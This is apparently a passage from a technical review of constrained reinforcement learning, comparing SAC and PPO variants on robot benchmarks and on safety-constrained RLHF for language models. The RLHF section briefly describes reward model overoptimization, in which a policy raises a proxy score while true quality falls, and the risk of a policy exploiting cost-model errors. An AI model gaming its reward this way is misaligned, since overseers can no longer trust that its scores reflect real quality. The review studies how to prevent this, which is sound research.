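That randomness helps SAC explore, but it can also change which policy maximizes SAC's objective. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, demonstrate this with a two-step problem. The agent first picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, where a second number within 0.1 of zero earns 1 and any other earns −20. A positive number leads to a bad state, where the agent earns −1 whatever second number it picks. The best policy is to go to the good state and pick a number within 0.1 of zero.

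SAC values a state by α log ∫ exp(Q/α) da, which rises with both the number of acceptable actions and their quality. At α = 1, the good state is worth about log(0.2 × e), or −0.61, because only 0.2 units of the action range are useful there. The bad state is worth log(2 × e⁻¹), or −0.31, because all two units are equally good. SAC therefore chooses the bad state, as it did in the experiment, while PPO learned to choose the good one.

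At other temperatures, the good state's advantage is about 2 − α log 10, so SAC chooses correctly when α is below 0.87. A common fixed setting of 0.2 is low enough in this example. But a range of acceptable actions ten times as wide adds α log 10 to the entropy value at every step, or 0.46 at α = 0.2. Over 20 steps, a robot's route with that wider range would gain about 9 more units of value than a narrow route from entropy alone, before discounting.

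Zhang and colleagues also prove that extra states can be added to any decision problem to make SAC's ideal policy as bad as the worst policy, without changing the true optimum. More data or better exploration would not help, because the error is in the objective. The theorem does not establish how common such problems are.

The experiments used six control tasks and five seeds. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor by setting each rotor's speed, and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall, and hopping. To find out why SAC failed on the vehicle, the researchers trained a second critic on the same stored data without the entropy term. In a critical state, this critic assigned higher values to steering back towards the path, which PPO also did, while SAC's usual critic assigned higher values to an action that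 took the vehicle further away. When the two critics disagreed strongly, using the second one corrected most of SAC's bad behaviour on the vehicle and the quadrotor. The replay buffer therefore already contained the necessary information, but the entropy term was preventing SAC from using it.

The wall task shows the opposite danger. The agent received a reward of 500 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 200 for hitting the wall. PPO learned to stop in front of the wall, where it had been rewarded for getting closer to the goal, and its actions became less random before it found a way around. In a constrained task, the same failure would produce a robot that stays safe but doesn't do its job.

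None of the six tasks had a cost limit, and a multiplier changes the argument. Suppose a fraction w of the actions in a state is safe, and the penalty makes every unsafe action worse by an amount G. SAC's ideal policy then keeps the probability of an unsafe action at 1 per cent if

G = α log(99(1 − w)/w).

At α = 0.2, the required penalty is 0.9 when half the actions are safe, 1.4 when a tenth are, and 1.8 when a hundredth are. An adaptive λ can raise the penalty this much, so a narrow safe range is not by itself a serious obstacle. However, λ does not penalize a wide region that is safe but far from the goal, so the entropy bonus can still draw the robot there and away from its task.

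Adjusting α automatically only partly solves the problem. It improved SAC on some of the tasks that needed precision, but never enough to beat PPO on them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual entropy target as only a heuristic. If the safe range for one motor is only 0.2 wide, a policy that stays within it can have an entropy of at most about −1.6, which is well below the usual target of −1. A designer who expects many such states should therefore lower the target.

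Two later works are relevant to the dispute but don't directly answer it. Zhan and colleagues object that the usual adjustment keeps entropy near the same target in all situations. They limit the entropy of a whole trajectory instead, which could in principle allow precise actions in critical states and more random ones elsewhere. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a policy-optimisation scheme that converges as the temperature falls to zero, where the entropy bonus would disappear.

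### Tuning effort

PPO has a reputation for being easier to tune, and some evidence supports it. *Reinforcement learning-based dynamic cleaning scheduling framework for solar energy system* (2026) trained PPO and SAC to decide when to clean solar panels. PPO reached a higher maximum reward in every test case, while SAC's reward fluctuated sharply, even after an automated search for good SAC settings. According to the paper, though, the search may have missed better ones.

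Li and colleagues used the recommended OmniSafe settings for their on-policy methods throughout. For the off-policy methods, they changed the discount factor and the multiplier's starting value and learning rate between benchmarks. They also failed to find stable settings for the original version of ORAC, another SAC-based method, on two of their three benchmarks.

PPO still needs tuning. In the *CRAX* experiments, a smaller clipping range more than tripled PPO-Lagrangian's reward on one task. Neither algorithm clearly needs less tuning of its network learning rates. For each algorithm, Zhang and colleagues used the same actor learning rate on five of six tasks (0.001 for SAC and 0.0003 for PPO) and a lower rate on the other.

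The multiplier's learning rate needs more care, because the two algorithms may update λ at very different intervals. If SAC used PPO-Lagrangian's rate of 0.035 and updated λ at every step, Adam could raise λ by 35 in one 1,000-step episode. Ishihara and colleagues used a higher rate, 0.1, but updated the multipliers only every 5,000 iterations, so each could rise by about 20 over the whole run.

### Simulator speed and the choice of base

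The speed of the environment determines whether saving samples also saves time. A physical robot that makes ten decisions per second needs 28 hours for a million steps and more than 11 days for ten million. SAC's sample efficiency is a major advantage on such a robot because training in fewer steps also reduces wear, supervision and unsafe events.

Suppose a simulator on a graphics processor produces 100,000 steps per second and one SAC update takes 5 milliseconds. PPO can collect ten million steps in under two minutes, plus the time for its updates. SAC with one update per step needs about 83 minutes of updates for one million steps. Li and colleagues sped up SAC on the velocity and driving tasks by running 64 or 128 environments in parallel and updating the networks less often. Updating less often makes training faster, but SAC learns less from each transition.

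PPO is therefore the sensible first choice when simulation is fast and unsafe steps in it harm no one, especially if the task demands precise actions. SAC is more attractive when each step is slow or expensive, or when important signals arrive rarely and late. A slow simulator can justify SAC even if the robot trains only in simulation. Ishihara and colleagues trained their distributional version of SAC in simulation and used it on the physical robot without further training. The robot stood up from all 19 starting poses they tried.

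If the robot has to learn on real hardware, SAC needs less data than PPO and so exposes the robot to less danger, but SAC's early actions can still be unsafe. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns against deploying SAC directly on a safety-critical drone without a safety layer. An untrained PPO policy needs the same protection.

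## Whether a limit on average cost is enough

In most benchmarks, a constrained policy is scored by its average episode cost. Suppose one robot has a cost of exactly 25 in every episode. Another has no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth, because it gets stuck in a hazard for a quarter of the episode. Both average 25, so both meet the usual limit of 25. A Lagrangian method treats them alike, since C(π) − d is zero for both and λ does not change.

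### For and against the average

A limit on average cost is easy to state and works with any learner that can handle a cost signal. An ordinary critic can predict expected cost, and the zero-duality-gap theorem applies to it. The average is also the right quantity to limit when harm simply adds up. For example, if the cost is gearbox wear, a fleet of a thousand robots wears out equally fast under two policies with the same average cost.

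A limit on average cost also limits the worst episodes a little. Keswani and colleagues show that if costs are never negative, the average cost of the worst fraction f of episodes is at most the overall mean divided by f. With a mean of 25, the worst tenth can average at most 250, so the second robot is the most extreme case the limit allows.

For many kinds of harm that is too much. One long collision may destroy a robot that would survive ten brief ones. An average limit can also permit violations in most episodes, as Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, illustrate with a two-step problem. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay still for neither. The limit is 1.95. A policy that moves 90 per cent of the time has an average cost of 1.8, yet 81 per cent of its episodes cost 2. (Each of those episodes is only 0.05 over the limit, so the example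 concerns how often violations happen, not how bad they are.)

Uneven costs are also harder to measure. For the second robot, 12 per cent of 20-episode batches contain no bad episodes. PPO-Lagrangian would then measure a cost of zero and lower λ, even though the policy is already at the cost limit.

### Conditional value at risk

One stricter requirement limits conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead of mean cost. CVaR at level f is the average cost of the worst fraction f of episodes, so at f = 1 it equals the mean.

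| f | CVaR if every episode costs 25 | CVaR if one in ten costs 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 250 |

To bring its CVaR at f = 0.1 down to 25, the second robot would have to get stuck in at most one episode in a hundred. Its average cost would then be at most 2.5, a tenth of the 25 that a limit on average cost allows, and it would lose whatever reward the risky behaviour earned.

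If a policy meets a CVaR limit, fewer than a fraction f of its episodes exceed that limit, so the strictness of the constraint depends heavily on f. At f = 0.5, nearly half of all episodes may exceed the limit, and a robot with a cost of 250 in one episode out of twenty still passes.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran each policy trained with standard methods for 100 episodes and averaged the ten worst. These are their results on the easier Point goal task, with three or four training runs per method and a limit of 25.

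| Method | Return | Average cost | CVaR at f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

On this task and two harder navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so their results are weak evidence that limiting average cost is not enough. CPO is better evidence because its average cost was within the limit, but its worst episodes cost over five times the limit. On a box-pushing task, SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76, so the worst tenth of episodes accounted for nearly all the cost.

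### Critics that predict a distribution

An ordinary cost critic predicts only an average, so it can't tell the actor which actions risk a very costly outcome. Yang and colleagues' algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), adds a second network that predicts the variance of the future discounted cost. If that cost follows a normal distribution, its CVaR is

Q_c + k√V_c,

where Q_c is the predicted mean, V_c is the predicted variance and k depends on f. It is about 0.80 at f = 0.5 and 1.75 at f = 0.1. The idea of computing CVaR directly from a critic's predicted distribution comes from *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), which applied it to returns.

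The mean has the usual Bellman target. The variance target is the average of (c + γC′)² minus the square of the predicted mean, where C′ is the cost that follows from the next state. WCSAC then replaces Q_c with the CVaR in SAC-Lagrangian's actor loss and λ update, so λ rises when the predicted CVaR, averaged over stored states, exceeds the limit. With a predicted mean of 2, variance of 1 and discounted limit of 2.5, SAC-Lagrangian would lower λ, but WCSAC at f = 0.1 would raise it because the CVaR is about 3.75. Yang and colleagues also recommend a low entropy target, or none, because a random policy adds risk.

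The normal distribution is a poor fit for rare accidents. Suppose an action leads to a future cost of 20 with probability 0.1 and no cost otherwise. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 6, so WCSAC's formula gives a CVaR of 12.5 at f = 0.1, but the true value is 20. In a later article, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) also tried quantile regression, which assumes no particular shape for the distribution. They found that the normal approximation may underestimate cost, whereas quantile regression makes the agent more cautious.

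A quantile critic predicts quantiles of the cost, such as the value that 90 per cent of outcomes stay below. The loss for that quantile penalises an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction settles near the 90th percentile. Averaging the highest quantiles gives the CVaR.

Even a perfect critic of this kind can fail to detect the second robot's problem. Suppose the robot gets stuck whenever the layout has a narrow gap, which happens in one episode out of ten. At the start of an episode, a critic that takes the layout as input predicts a cost of either 0 or 250 with certainty. The CVaR in each starting state therefore equals the mean, and its average over starting states is 25, so λ doesn't rise.

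Safe Langevin SAC, the variant by Keswani and colleagues, avoids this by computing the CVaR for the λ update from the measured costs of recent episodes. If the limit is 25 and the last ten episodes include nine with no cost and one with a cost of 250, the average cost equals the limit, but the CVaR exceeds it by 25 at f = 0.5 and by 225 at f = 0.1. The actor still learns from the critic, which is a quantile network.

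Measuring the tail of the cost distribution takes much more data than measuring the average. Tetteh and Fleming needed 100 episodes to get ten in the worst tenth. Those episodes took 100,000 steps, a tenth of their usual training run. A PPO batch of 20 episodes has only two in the worst tenth. Yang and colleagues consider it impractical to estimate CVaR directly from samples when episodes are long, so they use a critic. Keswani and colleagues set f at 0.5, which makes the estimate less noisy but the requirement weaker.

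### What a tail limit costs in return

Keswani and colleagues compared their own method, Safe Langevin SAC, with WCSAC using a quantile critic and with four methods that limit average cost (SAC and TD3, each with gradient or PID multiplier updates). Safe Langevin SAC had the highest return of any method within the limit on four of the six velocity tasks. On the four navigation tasks, limiting the tail of the cost distribution came with lower returns. The table gives the average return, with average cost in brackets.

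| Task | Best average-limited method within the limit | WCSAC | Safe Langevin SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point goal | 16.4 (17.4) | 5.5 (3.2) | 11.0 (16.9) |
| Car goal | 23.9 (21.5) | 10.3 (6.8) | 22.2 (10.1) |
| Point circle | 69.6 (4.0) | 36.4 (10.7) | 46.7 (19.2) |
| Car circle | 28.4 (11.3) | 17.0 (15.8) | 17.7 (8.9) |

The first column shows the best of four methods, which favors the average limit. Safe Langevin SAC also adds noise when training its reward critics, so the tail limit is not the only difference. More seriously, the comparison reports only average costs, so it does not show whether either method reduced the tail. Safe Langevin SAC took 6.6 hours to run a million steps on the Ant task, a modest increase over the 5.6 hours for SAC-Lagrangian.

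Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail of the cost distribution but could not control it on navigation tasks. They made 38 training runs with four kinds of stricter constraint, including a quantile critic, a multiplier driven by measured CVaR and a remaining budget added to the state. On the easier Point goal task, stronger constraints pushed the return towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130. This may be because a robot that makes no progress can still come to rest in a hazard.

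High costs in the tail were much easier to control on velocity tasks. OQ-SAC, the study's own SAC variant, penalises the worst quarter of predicted costs, with a weight set by hand for each task. Its CVaR stayed within 25 in every run on three of four tasks. But predicting the tail may not explain this result. On Hopper, a version that penalised the average predicted cost was just as safe and had a higher average return (1,246 against 877), although returns varied widely between runs.

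Lowering the limit on average cost can also keep cost down in individual episodes. In single runs on half-cheetah, SAC-Lagrangian trained with a limit of 10 had no cost in any test episode and a return of 1,693, while OQ-SAC had a return of 2,868.

They argue that a method can control the tail of the cost distribution only if the policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. OQ-SAC stayed within the limit in every test episode on half-cheetah but in only 7 per cent of test episodes on the Point button task. However, most of the 38 runs lasted one million steps, and each setting used only one seed. The navigation results may therefore reflect short training as well as a real conflict between safety and reward.

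### A limit from every state

Another stricter requirement limits the expected future cost from each state separately. If the robot's expected cost is 0 in open layouts and 250 in layouts with a narrow gap, the narrow-gap layouts exceed any limit below 250, however rare they are. A distributional critic can miss this case. The requirement still allows high costs that occur by chance from any state, as long as the expected cost stays within the limit. Because costs are never negative, a limit of zero rules out any chance of a positive cost.

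A single multiplier, λ, is poorly suited to enforcing a cost limit in every state. A λ high enough to keep a robot safe in narrow gaps makes it too cautious on open ground, while a lower one leaves the gaps dangerous. Each state needs its own multiplier, which should be zero wherever the policy is safely within the limit. A continuous state space has infinitely many states, so a neural network has to predict λ(s).

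Training a network to set a multiplier for each state by the usual multiplier rule causes worse oscillation than training a single multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons. Raising the multiplier for a hazardous state also raises it for safe states nearby, and as the policy changes, training on new states can erase penalties still needed elsewhere.

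A tiny linear network shows the first problem. Let λ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights at zero. A state inside a hazard has inputs (1, 0) and exceeds its limit by 1, while a safe state beside it has inputs (0.8, 0.6) and is 0.1 under. One gradient step of size 1 changes the weights to

(1, 0) − 0.1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.92, −0.06).

λ rises to 0.92 in the hazard, as intended, but also to 0.70 in the safe state, where it should have stayed at zero.

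Zhang and colleagues' method, ALaM, first calculates what λ should be in each sampled state:

target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρ × excess(s)),

where ρ is the strength of a quadratic penalty and the excess is the predicted future cost minus the limit. It then trains the network to match these targets by ordinary regression. In the example with ρ = 1, the targets are 1 and 0, and weights of (1, −1.33) fit both exactly. As in CAL, the actor uses the same expression as its weight on cost, so the penalty responds before the network has learned it. ALaM updates the multiplier network only once every 200 policy updates, with five regression steps each time. It takes the higher of two cost critics' predictions.

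The experiments ran for four million steps on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds. SAC-Lagrangian, SAC with PID control and an earlier multiplier network all used the same SAC learner as ALaM, so differences in results should come mainly from how each method handles the constraint. ALaM's tolerance was a discounted cost of 0.1 from each state, or about one unsafe step per 1,000 if costs are spread evenly over time.

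The learning curves of SAC-Lagrangian and the earlier network oscillated strongly. PID control damped the swings but often reduced the return. On the button tasks, SAC-Lagrangian far exceeded the cost limit, and PID control was too cautious. Zhang and colleagues rescaled each task's results between the worst and best method, then averaged them across tasks. ALaM had the highest return and lowest cost on this measure, but the rescaling hides how large the differences were. Replacing ALaM's regression with gradient steps brought back much of the oscillation, which is the most direct evidence for the method.

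The learned multipliers also made physical sense. As the robot's speed increased, λ rose around obstacles, because the robot needed more room to brake, and fell inside them, because the robot would leave sooner. At high speed, the earlier network gave a high λ almost everywhere.

In principle, requiring a policy to meet a cost limit from every state cannot raise the best achievable return, since any policy that does so also meets the same limit on average. ALaM's higher returns therefore come from steadier training. Tetteh and Fleming had no such success on the easier Point goal task with 13 configurations built around a critic that predicts future violations, some of them with state-dependent multipliers. The two results do not contradict each other, because Tetteh and Fleming trained for less time and judged success by the worst episodes, whereas Zhang and colleagues report average episode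 costs.

### Long runs of unsafe steps

Neither CVaR nor a cost limit that applies from every state distinguishes one long violation from several short ones with the same total cost. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a measure that does, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, EMCC divides the length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode. It then takes the highest value in each batch of episodes and averages these values over the batches in each third of training.

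Their example has two paths with similar total costs around a forbidden circle. One path stays inside the circle for 8 steps in a row, while the other never stays inside for more than 3. They argue that the second path does less harm and that the critic learns more from it, because it keeps crossing the boundary that the agent has to learn.

| Task and method | Cost rate | EMCC in each third of training |
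|---|---|---|
| Forbidden circle, hardest level: CPO | 0.11 | 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 |
| Forbidden circle, hardest level: WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56, 0.57, 0.50 |
| Point circle: TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.58 |
| Point circle: SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.21 |

CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, but WCSAC's longest violations were much longer late in training. WCSAC, which is designed for worst cases, still produced the safer final policy. Its average cost was 0.01, while CPO's was 8.28, above the limit of 5.

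The comparison between TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian is less reliable because the on-policy methods collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch and SAC collected only one. The maximum over 10 or 20 episodes tends to be higher than the value from a single episode. CPO's low scores are more convincing because this bias tends to raise them.

EMCC can also be low for an agent that behaves unsafely. On the forbidden circle, TRPO-Lagrangian often had the lowest scores late in training because it took the shortest route through the zone, incurring a cost of 9 in every episode. Eckel and colleagues therefore interpret EMCC alongside total cost. They use it only for evaluation and leave training on it to future work. A designer could approximate such training now by assigning a cost of k to the kth consecutive unsafe step, so that eight unsafe steps in a row would total 36 and eight isolated ones would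 total 8. The agent would then need to observe the length of the current run.

### Guarantees with learned critics

Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in a critic's CVaR is at most δ/√f, where δ is the root-mean-square error of its quantiles. If δ is 1, the bound is 1.4 at f = 0.5 and 3.2 at f = 0.1, which exceeds the discounted limit of 2.5. Subtracting this margin from the limit would give a guarantee for the CVaR that the critic predicts, but calculating δ requires the true cost distribution. Their experiments omit the margin because, they argue, the critic's training loss quickly becomes small. But a small loss shows that the critic agrees with its own targets, which can also be wrong. In a driving test with a limit of 0.1, every method, including theirs, stayed above it.

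Zhang and colleagues prove that ALaM's multipliers converge and that any policy its training converges to is optimal. They assume that the networks represent every function exactly, that each policy update finds the true optimum, and that return is concave and cost is convex in the policy. They acknowledge that they need the last assumption because the usual way to avoid it is hard to extend to infinitely many multipliers.

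One of the few results that survives bad critics concerns only the average. Simsir and colleagues raise λ by η(Ĉ − d)/d at each update, where Ĉ is the recent measured cost, and cap it at λ_max. If λ never reaches the cap, the average of Ĉ over N updates is at most

d + d(λ_max − λ₀)/(ηN),

where λ₀ is the starting value. With d = 25, room for λ to rise by 10, η = 0.1 and 1,000 updates, that is 27.5. The result holds because larger violations would have pushed λ into the cap. It covers the measured average over training, so any single policy or episode can still be far over the limit.

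Stronger guarantees require knowledge that a critic trained from scratch lacks. Action filters get it from a model of the system. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a fallback policy and a learned model with calibrated uncertainty. At each step, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of switching to the fallback. If the total would reach the limit, the fallback takes over permanently. As long as the model's error bounds hold, the expected cost stays within the limit throughout learning with a chosen probability. This guarantee still covers only expected cost, so a robot could satisfy it and get stuck in one episode out of ten.

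## PPO with a cost model in language-model training

Training a language model using PPO with a cost model is otherwise close to PPO-Lagrangian, but the cost can be wrong because a neural network estimates how harmful each answer is. The cost limit applies to these estimates. In the robot benchmarks, by contrast, the simulator identifies every unsafe step correctly.

### Text as a decision problem

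A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a CMDP because acceptable language must satisfy constraints as well as earn reward.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A reward model R(x, y) then learns to score answer y to prompt x so that the probability of people preferring y₁ to y₂ is σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). A gap of 2 means an 88 per cent chance. PPO receives the score at the last token and maximises

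average R(x, y) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. In practice, PPO subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from the reward at every token. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5, writing it costs 0.16 at β = 0.1. PPO's clip compares the policy only with the one that wrote the current batch, so many small steps can add up to a large change. The KL penalty measures the whole distance from the start.

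This penalty is not a safety constraint, because it discourages all change, including change for the better. Suppose the starting model answers a dangerous question harmfully half the time, and the reward model scores the harmful answer 0.2 higher because it is more complete. For a fixed multiplier, the best policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((R − λC)/β),

where C is the cost of the answer. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0, the model gives the harmful answer 88 per cent of the time, and a larger β only brings that back towards 50. If the harmful answer has a cost of 1 and the harmless one −1, λ = 0.25 reduces the figure to 5 per cent. The KL term does make λ easier to adjust, because it smooths the policy's response to λ as SAC's entropy bonus does.

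### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of PPO-Lagrangian in this setting. Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Separating the questions made the labels more consistent. Annotators agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

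The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The cost model C(x, y) learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together, by minimising

−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − Σ log σ(sC),

where the sum covers both answers, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term alone would leave the zero point arbitrary, since adding 5 to every score changes no difference between scores. The second pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below, which gives a limit of zero a meaning.

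Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero, but they considered that too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Two critics predict the final reward and cost from partial answers. PPO subtracts λ times the cost objective from the reward objective and divides the result by 1 + λ. The KL penalty, with coefficient β, is split equally between the reward and the cost, so its weight after the division is β/2 whatever the value of λ. If the whole penalty were in the reward, a high λ would weaken it just when the policy is changing most.

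The published loss clips the cost term by taking the minimum, as PPO does for reward, whereas P3O takes the maximum. As a result, the loss stops discouraging a harmful token once the token's probability has grown by more than a factor of 1 + ε.

The multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive:

λ ← λ exp(αλ(C̄ − d)),

where C̄ is a moving average of the cost model's scores and α is now a learning rate. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 5 above the limit, one update raises λ from 1 to 1.22, but only from 0.1 to 0.102. After a long safe period has shrunk λ, the penalty therefore recovers slowly.

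Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran three rounds of training. In each round, they collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and ran PPO again. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers.

| Round | Cost limit | Starting λ | Cost model's accuracy at ranking harm | Accuracy at separating safe from unsafe |
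|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 74.2% | 85.9% |

On the evaluation prompts, human annotators judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose. Because people judged the answers, the policy could not have achieved this result merely by exploiting errors in the cost model. But the prompts, labels and scoring models all changed between rounds, so the drop shows the effect of the whole procedure, not of the multiplier alone.

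Dai and colleagues compared an adaptive multiplier with fixed penalties, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but fell short of the adaptive multiplier on both objectives, with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Holding reward models at a threshold

Constraints can also protect against errors in the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) shows that training against a reward model past some point keeps raising its score but lowers the quality the score is meant to measure.

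In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with two automatic scores as rewards. One measured word overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking or informing. An average of other text metrics stood in for true quality. Maximising either score alone first raised this average and then lowered it. The paper calls the score at which the average peaks the proxy point, and uses it as a constraint threshold. The best pair of thresholds differed from the two separate proxy points because the scores were correlated.

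Their best method reverses the usual roles of the scores and the KL divergence. PPO minimises the KL divergence from the starting model, subject to each score equalling its threshold. The multipliers can range from −1 to 1, so a negative one pushes down a score that is above its threshold. This method had the best final quality over five seeds, slightly ahead of a version that only required each score to reach its threshold. It also stayed more stable than ordinary PPO when training ran three times as long. Thresholds 10 per cent higher or lower gave worse results.

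Two of the adjustments Moskovitz and colleagues made match findings from robots. They updated the multipliers using the rewards actually received, because early value estimates were inaccurate enough to move the multipliers in the wrong direction. They also kept momentum low in the multipliers' optimiser, because momentum left the multipliers high after the constraint had been met. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the method with a learned reward model, but replaced the function that bounded the multipliers with simple clipping because the function made them adjust too slowly.

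The method needs some access to true quality to find the thresholds, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only two rewards on one small model.

### When harmless answers offset harmful ones

A limit on average cost is weaker for language models than for robots. A robot's cost is never negative, so a safe episode can offset a dangerous one only by adding zero to the total, whereas a cost model's score has no lower bound. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two answers with costs of −10 and 5. Their average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, even though the second answer is harmful. The paper calls this offsetting "safety compensation".

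RePO replaces each cost with max(0, C), so a very safe answer to one prompt can't offset an unsafe answer to another. PPO trains on reward alone for safe answers and on reward minus λ times cost for unsafe ones. Since the new cost can't be negative, λ never falls, and RePO caps it. The table shows the percentage of safe answers.

| Starting model | Training | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
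|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Supervised only | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama results show compensation directly, with very safe answers offsetting harmful ones in the average. Safe RLHF's average cost was −6.9, far inside the limit, yet 23 per cent of its answers scored as harmful. The cost-model column overstates the safety of both Safe RLHF and RePO, because both were trained against the same cost model. GPT-4 judged a different mix of prompts and was stricter even with the starting models, but it also ranked RePO well ahead.

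Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different weakness, which is that a model may meet its cost limit by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains against a pessimistic estimate of average cost, then tests the finished model on held-out prompts. It releases the model only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 0 and the average cost in the test is −0.1, with a standard deviation of 4. At 90 per cent confidence, the bound is about −0.02 with 4,000 test answers, so the model passes, and about 0.06 with 1,000, so it fails.

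HC-RLHF met all five of the cost limits tested, which ranged from 0 to −12, and Safe RLHF met three, with one run per method at each limit. HC-RLHF's guarantee covers only the cost model's average score on prompts like those in training, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones. Chittepu and colleagues also leave out the safety-label term that Dai and colleagues used to fix the zero point of the cost scores. A limit of zero on their scores therefore has no definite connection to what people consider safe.

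Other proposals change the constraint or the penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a method that constrains the whole distribution of costs, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty.

### Constraints without a value network

PPO's critic for a language model is usually about as large as the model itself, and Safe RLHF needs two. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes them, as Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*. It samples several answers to the same prompt and computes each advantage as

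(score − group average) / group standard deviation.

The rest of the update keeps PPO's clip. If the constraint is added by using reward minus λ times cost as the score, dividing by the standard deviation of the scores can cancel the effect of the multiplier λ. Suppose the reward on a dangerous prompt is 1 minus the probability p that the answer is harmful, and the cost is p. The score is then 1 − (1 + λ)p. For two answers with p = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the scores are 0.9 and 0.5 at λ = 0, and 0.5 and −1.5 at λ = 4. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1 and −1 in both cases. Han (2026) found this effect in practice in *Safety as a Budget*, where the multiplier climbed above 3 without reducing harm.

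When the reward and cost signals differ, the multiplier doesn't cancel completely, but changing one multiplier alters the effective weight of every other term. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) therefore standardises the reward and each cost separately within the group, then applies the multipliers. *SafeDojo* (2026) does the same for robots controlled by vision-language models.

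Separate standardisation also distorts the costs. If one answer in a group of eight breaks a yes-or-no constraint, its standardised cost is 2.6, but if four do, each has a standardised cost of 1. If all eight do, every cost advantage is zero, so λ rises but the group provides no information about how to comply. Girgis and colleagues accept that their update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly.

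The experiments covered simulated driving, with limits on collisions and leaving the road, and school mathematics, where the model had to keep its answers short without losing accuracy. All figures are between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

| Test | PPO-Lagrangian | GRPO, mixed before standardising | GRPO, standardised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score, real scenes | 0.737 | 0.743 | 0.774 |
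| Driving score, synthetic scenes | 0.536 | 0.436 | 0.516 |
| No collision at fault, real scenes | 0.986 | 0.955 | 0.957 |
| Correct answers, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.712 |
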